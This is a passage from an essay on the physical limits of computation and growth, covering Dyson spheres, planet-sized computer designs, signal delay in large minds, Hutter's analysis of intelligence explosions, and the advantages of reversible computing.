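Sandberg extrapolated further, while stressing that the trends would have to break. By his figures, in about 300 years humanity would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in 911 years it would need the Sun's whole output. In about 1,600 years, it would have used up the mass-energy of the solar system. These dates match the growth of electricity use, which was doubling every 19.3 years. Total energy use was doubling only every 44.8 years, and at that rate the first two milestones would take about 600 and 2,000 years. The Sun's output is 44 doublings above today's 20 terawatts, so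 an automated economy that doubled every year would reach it in 44 years if it could keep up that pace in space.

The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so once a civilisation expands beyond the Sun, the speed of light limits its growth. The volume it can reach in time t grows at most as t³. After 1,000 years of expansion at almost the speed of light, it would need another 260 years to double that volume, and after a million years it would need another 260,000.

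Memory could grow slightly faster than this, as Sandberg shows using the Bekenstein bound. The bound limits the information I in a region to a constant K times its mass and radius, where K is 2.6×10⁴³ bits per kilogram per metre. After a time t, light has travelled a distance ct. If matter has density ρ, the region within that distance has a mass of (4π/3)c³t³ρ, and therefore

I ≤ (4π/3) K c⁴ρ t⁴.

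The limit on information grows as the fourth power of time, so doubling the time allows 16 times as much, but exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed power. At the density of matter in our part of the galaxy, a memory that started at one bit and doubled every year would reach the limit in about 325 years. This calculation ignores the expansion of the universe, which would lower the limit. A cosmological constant would also stop the limit from rising for ever.

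### How much energy a singularity would need

Loosely speaking, a technological singularity is a time when progress becomes so fast that life changes completely. Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term and finds that they imply very different energy demands.

| Meaning of "singularity" | Energy it would need |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | More or less than today, depending on how fast efficiency improves |
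| Self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion or the arrival of superintelligence | Unknown: little if it takes a few good ideas, a great deal if it takes an enormous search |
| A time beyond which nobody can predict events | No particular amount |
| A sudden reorganisation of society | Perhaps a fixed amount, as ice needs heat to melt, or perhaps none |
| Growth so fast that it causes repeated crises | More and more, until that kind of growth breaks down |
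| The halfway point in civilisation's development | No particular amount |
| Infinite progress | Ruled out in an ordinary universe by the t⁴ limit |

Faster progress might also use energy more intensely without using much in total. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has argued that more complex systems use more watts per kilogram, and that for technology this figure may grow as quickly as Moore's law. Suppose a machine uses 1,000 watts per kilogram and the figure doubles every two years. After 43 years, the machine would use the energy equivalent of its own mass in a year. By then, if it had the density of water and could cool only by radiating, its radius would have to be no more than about 60 nanometres to keep its temperature from rising above 1,000 kelvin. Sandberg concludes that growth of this kind would happen in small, intense bursts that use up local resources.

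The three meanings that matter most for AI are in the row marked "unknown". Physics limits how much computing a civilisation could do, but it doesn't determine how much computing superintelligence requires.

### A shell around the Sun

A computer that used all the Sun's energy would also need somewhere to put its waste heat. Suppose that builders surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, either a solid shell or a dense swarm of satellites, that absorbs the Sun's whole output, L, of 3.83×10²⁶ watts. If the shell has a temperature T and uses all its energy for erasing bits, it can erase L/(kT ln 2) of them per second. To radiate the heat away, its radius R must satisfy

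4πR²σT⁴ = L,

where σ is 5.67×10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 kelvin, the Sun pays for about 1.3×10⁴⁷ erasures a second, and the shell's radius is about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, estimates that the solar system contains 1.7×10²⁶ kilograms of material, excluding the Sun and all hydrogen and helium. The table shows how much of this material would be available per square metre of shell.

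| Shell temperature (kelvin) | Radius (Earth–Sun distances) | Erasures per second | Material per square metre | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 4×10⁴⁶ | 25 tonnes | 2.6 minutes |
| 300 | 1.7 | 1.3×10⁴⁷ | 200 kilograms | 29 minutes |
| 30 | 170 | 1.3×10⁴⁸ | 20 grams | 2 days |

Cooling the shell from 300 to 30 kelvin allows ten times as many erasures, but the shell has to be a hundred times wider, with 10,000 times the area. Each square metre of it, including the computers, would weigh a quarter as much as a square metre of printer paper. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) likewise finds strongly diminishing returns from larger shells, even though they extract more work from starlight and need less energy for each computation.

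Wright (2023) concludes in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that builders would generally get the most from their material by making the shell very small and hot. The 1,000-kelvin shell has less than 1% of the area of the 300-kelvin one but can perform more than a quarter as many erasures. Wright also corrects the simple formula. Thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than its energy divided by its temperature, so in principle the shell could erase up to a third more bits.

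Robert Bradbury proposed a more elaborate design called a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls, with several shells, each powered by the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright finds little or no advantage in the extra shells. For example, an inner shell at 600 kelvin can use the Sun's energy to erase half as many bits as a single shell at 300 kelvin could. An ideal engine then turns half the waste heat into work, which an outer shell at 300 kelvin uses to erase the other half. Together, the two shells erase the same number of bits as the single shell.

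### Designs for giant computers

Sandberg sketched a planet-sized computer called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processors would form a layer only 1,350 metres deep, because the connections between them would fill almost all of the interior. Fusion reactors outside the ball would power it.

Zeus would run at 4 kelvin. At that temperature it could radiate only about 10¹⁰ watts, the output of ten large power stations, which limits it to 2.6×10³² bit erasures a second. Sandberg estimates that it could still perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, because most of them would be reversible. This would require erasing no more than one bit per 40 quadrillion operations, including erasures for error correction.

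A second design, Uranos, is a swarm of solar collectors and computers orbiting the Sun at Earth's distance. It could perform 10⁵¹ operations and roughly 10⁴⁶ erasures a second. It performs only a hundred times as many operations as Zeus but tens of trillions of times as many erasures, so it could tolerate far more errors and take in far more new information. Sandberg suggests combining the two designs, with computers like Zeus storing information and the swarm processing it.

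Sandberg's most extreme design, Chronos, would pack the mass of about 200,000 Suns into a ball with a radius of 100 kilometres. The design relies on rotation to stop the ball from becoming a black hole. But a non-rotating object of that mass would be a black hole if its radius were less than about 600,000 kilometres, and nothing as small as Chronos could spin fast enough to avoid becoming one.

Laughlin and Adams proposed using an old, swollen star that gives off carbon-rich dust. As the dust grains drifted outwards, they would assemble into tiny computers that communicate by radio. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), the best size for the cloud would be about 220 times the Earth–Sun distance, with a temperature of 150 to 200 kelvin and a mass similar to the Earth's. It could process up to 3×10⁵⁰ bits a second, over 2,000 times as many as a 300-kelvin shell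 around the Sun.

The star would keep blowing the computers away, so the civilisation would have to rebuild the cloud about every 300 years, and the star would stay in this phase for only about 10,000 years. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that a civilisation was unlikely to stop growing for billions of years until its star reached this phase. This is a strong objection to building the cloud around a civilisation's own star, but a civilisation that could travel might find a suitable star elsewhere.

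### How delay limits a single mind

A huge computer can hold a great many minds, but it's hard for it to work as one mind because signals take time to cross it. Sandberg measures the problem with the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time per step).

S is the number of steps that one part of a computer completes while waiting for a signal from the far side. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and its cells take about a thousandth of a second per step, so S is about 1. For Zeus, whose circuits switch in a trillionth of a second, S is 40 billion.

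People's minds act as a whole on a timescale of roughly a tenth of a second. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in that time, which Sandberg takes as the maximum size of a human-like mind that thinks at human speed. A mind that thought a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres.

If a mind spread across the 300-kelvin shell needed to exchange signals across its full width as often per thought as a brain does, a thought that takes a person one second would take it nearly five hours. Across the 30-kelvin shell, the same thought would take 20 days. Cooling the shell from 300 to 30 kelvin allows ten times as many erasures but makes such a mind a hundred times slower.

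Sandberg points out that a large mind need not work this way. In the human brain, fast local systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems step in when necessary. People experience themselves as a single mind, and often believe they consciously chose actions that a lower system had already taken. A larger mind could have more levels, with the highest taking hours or days to make decisions. From the outside, it might be hard to tell such a mind from a well-organised society.

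### Whether more computation means more intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is just a rapid increase in computing resources. He also describes inward and outward explosions, neither of which necessarily makes any mind more intelligent. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an increasingly efficient computer. In an outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency, so total computing power grows.

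Hutter imagines a society of simulated people that keeps getting more computing power. If it uses that power to speed up everyone and their surroundings equally, the only change anyone inside notices is that the outside world seems to slow down.

If it adds more people instead, each one is only as intelligent as before. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. At the lower figure, and with 1,000 erasures per operation, a 300-kelvin shell around the Sun could run about 10²⁹ minds. They might be more intelligent together, as ants seem to be in a colony, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how good it is.

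Speeding up the people but not their surroundings is more promising. It gives them more time to think about each thing they observe, so their decisions should improve, though perhaps only until they have learned all they can from the available information.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a blunter argument against speed from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that however fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human player at chess. This shows that speed can't make up for a method that doesn't work. But instead of running the same system faster, AI developers can use extra computing to train larger models or try more possibilities. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms give better answers when they have more time, though on realistic learning problems the improvement often levels off.

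Intelligence may also have a maximum. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that no player can improve on. Chess has one too, although no computer could practically find it by searching every possible game. Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and measured it on a scale from 0 to 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it. On this scale, machines can keep getting closer to the maximum but can't improve without limit.

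Superintelligence may still be possible. Hutter doubts that human intelligence is close to the maximum, though he can't rule it out. Even near the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide every contest, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

Critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion argue that even very intelligent machines might not speed up growth much, because progress depends on many technologies at once. Several of these are close to their limits. Electric motors, pumps and power lines are already around 90% efficient, and messages travel at close to the speed of light. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, yet world economic growth slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

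Slower population growth explains part of that decline, and early computers could take over only a few kinds of work. Many other technologies could still improve a lot. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while real ones deliver about four. Crops turn only about 0.1% of sunlight into food. The critics' argument is stronger against endless gains in efficiency than against growth in power, because an automated economy could grow by building more of the machines it already had.

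### When a better algorithm is worth more than a star

Chess shows how much a better algorithm can achieve. Suppose that a one-gigawatt computer examines 10¹⁸ positions a second and that each position has 35 legal moves. In one second, it can check every possible sequence of about 12 moves, counting each player's moves separately. With the Sun's entire output and the same efficiency, it could check sequences of about 23 moves. But a method called alpha-beta pruning skips moves that can't affect the final choice. In the best case, it examines only about the square root of the number of positions, so the one-gigawatt computer could look about 23 moves ahead, as far as the Sun-powered computer could without pruning.

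A second star would only double the power. If intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources, as Altman testified, going from 30 gigawatts to the Sun's output would be 16 tenfold steps, and a second Sun would add less than a third of a step. Sending a question to the nearest star and getting an answer would also take at least eight and a half years. Another star would therefore be useful mainly for separate tasks that don't need quick replies, such as running more minds.

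Some algorithms have almost no room for improvement. Any method that sorts a million names by comparing them in pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and good existing methods come close to that. Once a civilisation knows the best algorithm, it needs more power or more efficient hardware to do more of the same work.

Extra reversible hardware can substitute for the power of a second star if there is enough matter nearby to build it. Suppose N reversible gates each perform r operations a second, and the energy each operation dissipates is proportional to r. Their total power P is proportional to Nr², so their total speed, Nr, is proportional to √(NP). Adding a second star with its own computers doubles both N and P, which doubles the total speed. A civilisation could get the same speed from its first star, using the same power as before, by building four times as many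 gates and running them at half the speed.

Earley (2020), who co-founded the reversible-chip company Vaire, shows in *Engines of Parsimony* that this advantage of reversible computers grows with size. The paper considers a ball of computing material with radius R that loses heat through its surface. An irreversible computer's speed is proportional to the surface area, or R², because the surface limits how fast it can lose heat. A reversible computer can fill the ball with slow gates, which makes its speed proportional to √(area × volume), or R^(5/2). If the ball becomes ten times wider, the irreversible computer becomes 100 times faster and the reversible one 316 times faster. The advantage shrinks only when the computer is so massive that it is close to becoming a black hole.

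Slow gates don't help with a calculation in which each step needs the previous answer. Errors also limit the method. Once correcting them uses more energy than friction does, slowing the gates further saves no energy, and another star would be more useful than additional reversible hardware.

On Earth today, the balance is different because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. A chip that used no electricity would save its owner only 6% or 7%, and if it were also slow, the owner would have to buy more chips to do the same work. Using rough figures for Meta, Laughlin calculated in *reversible* that if hardware spending stayed level while power use rose 40% a year, electricity would become the larger cost after about eight years.
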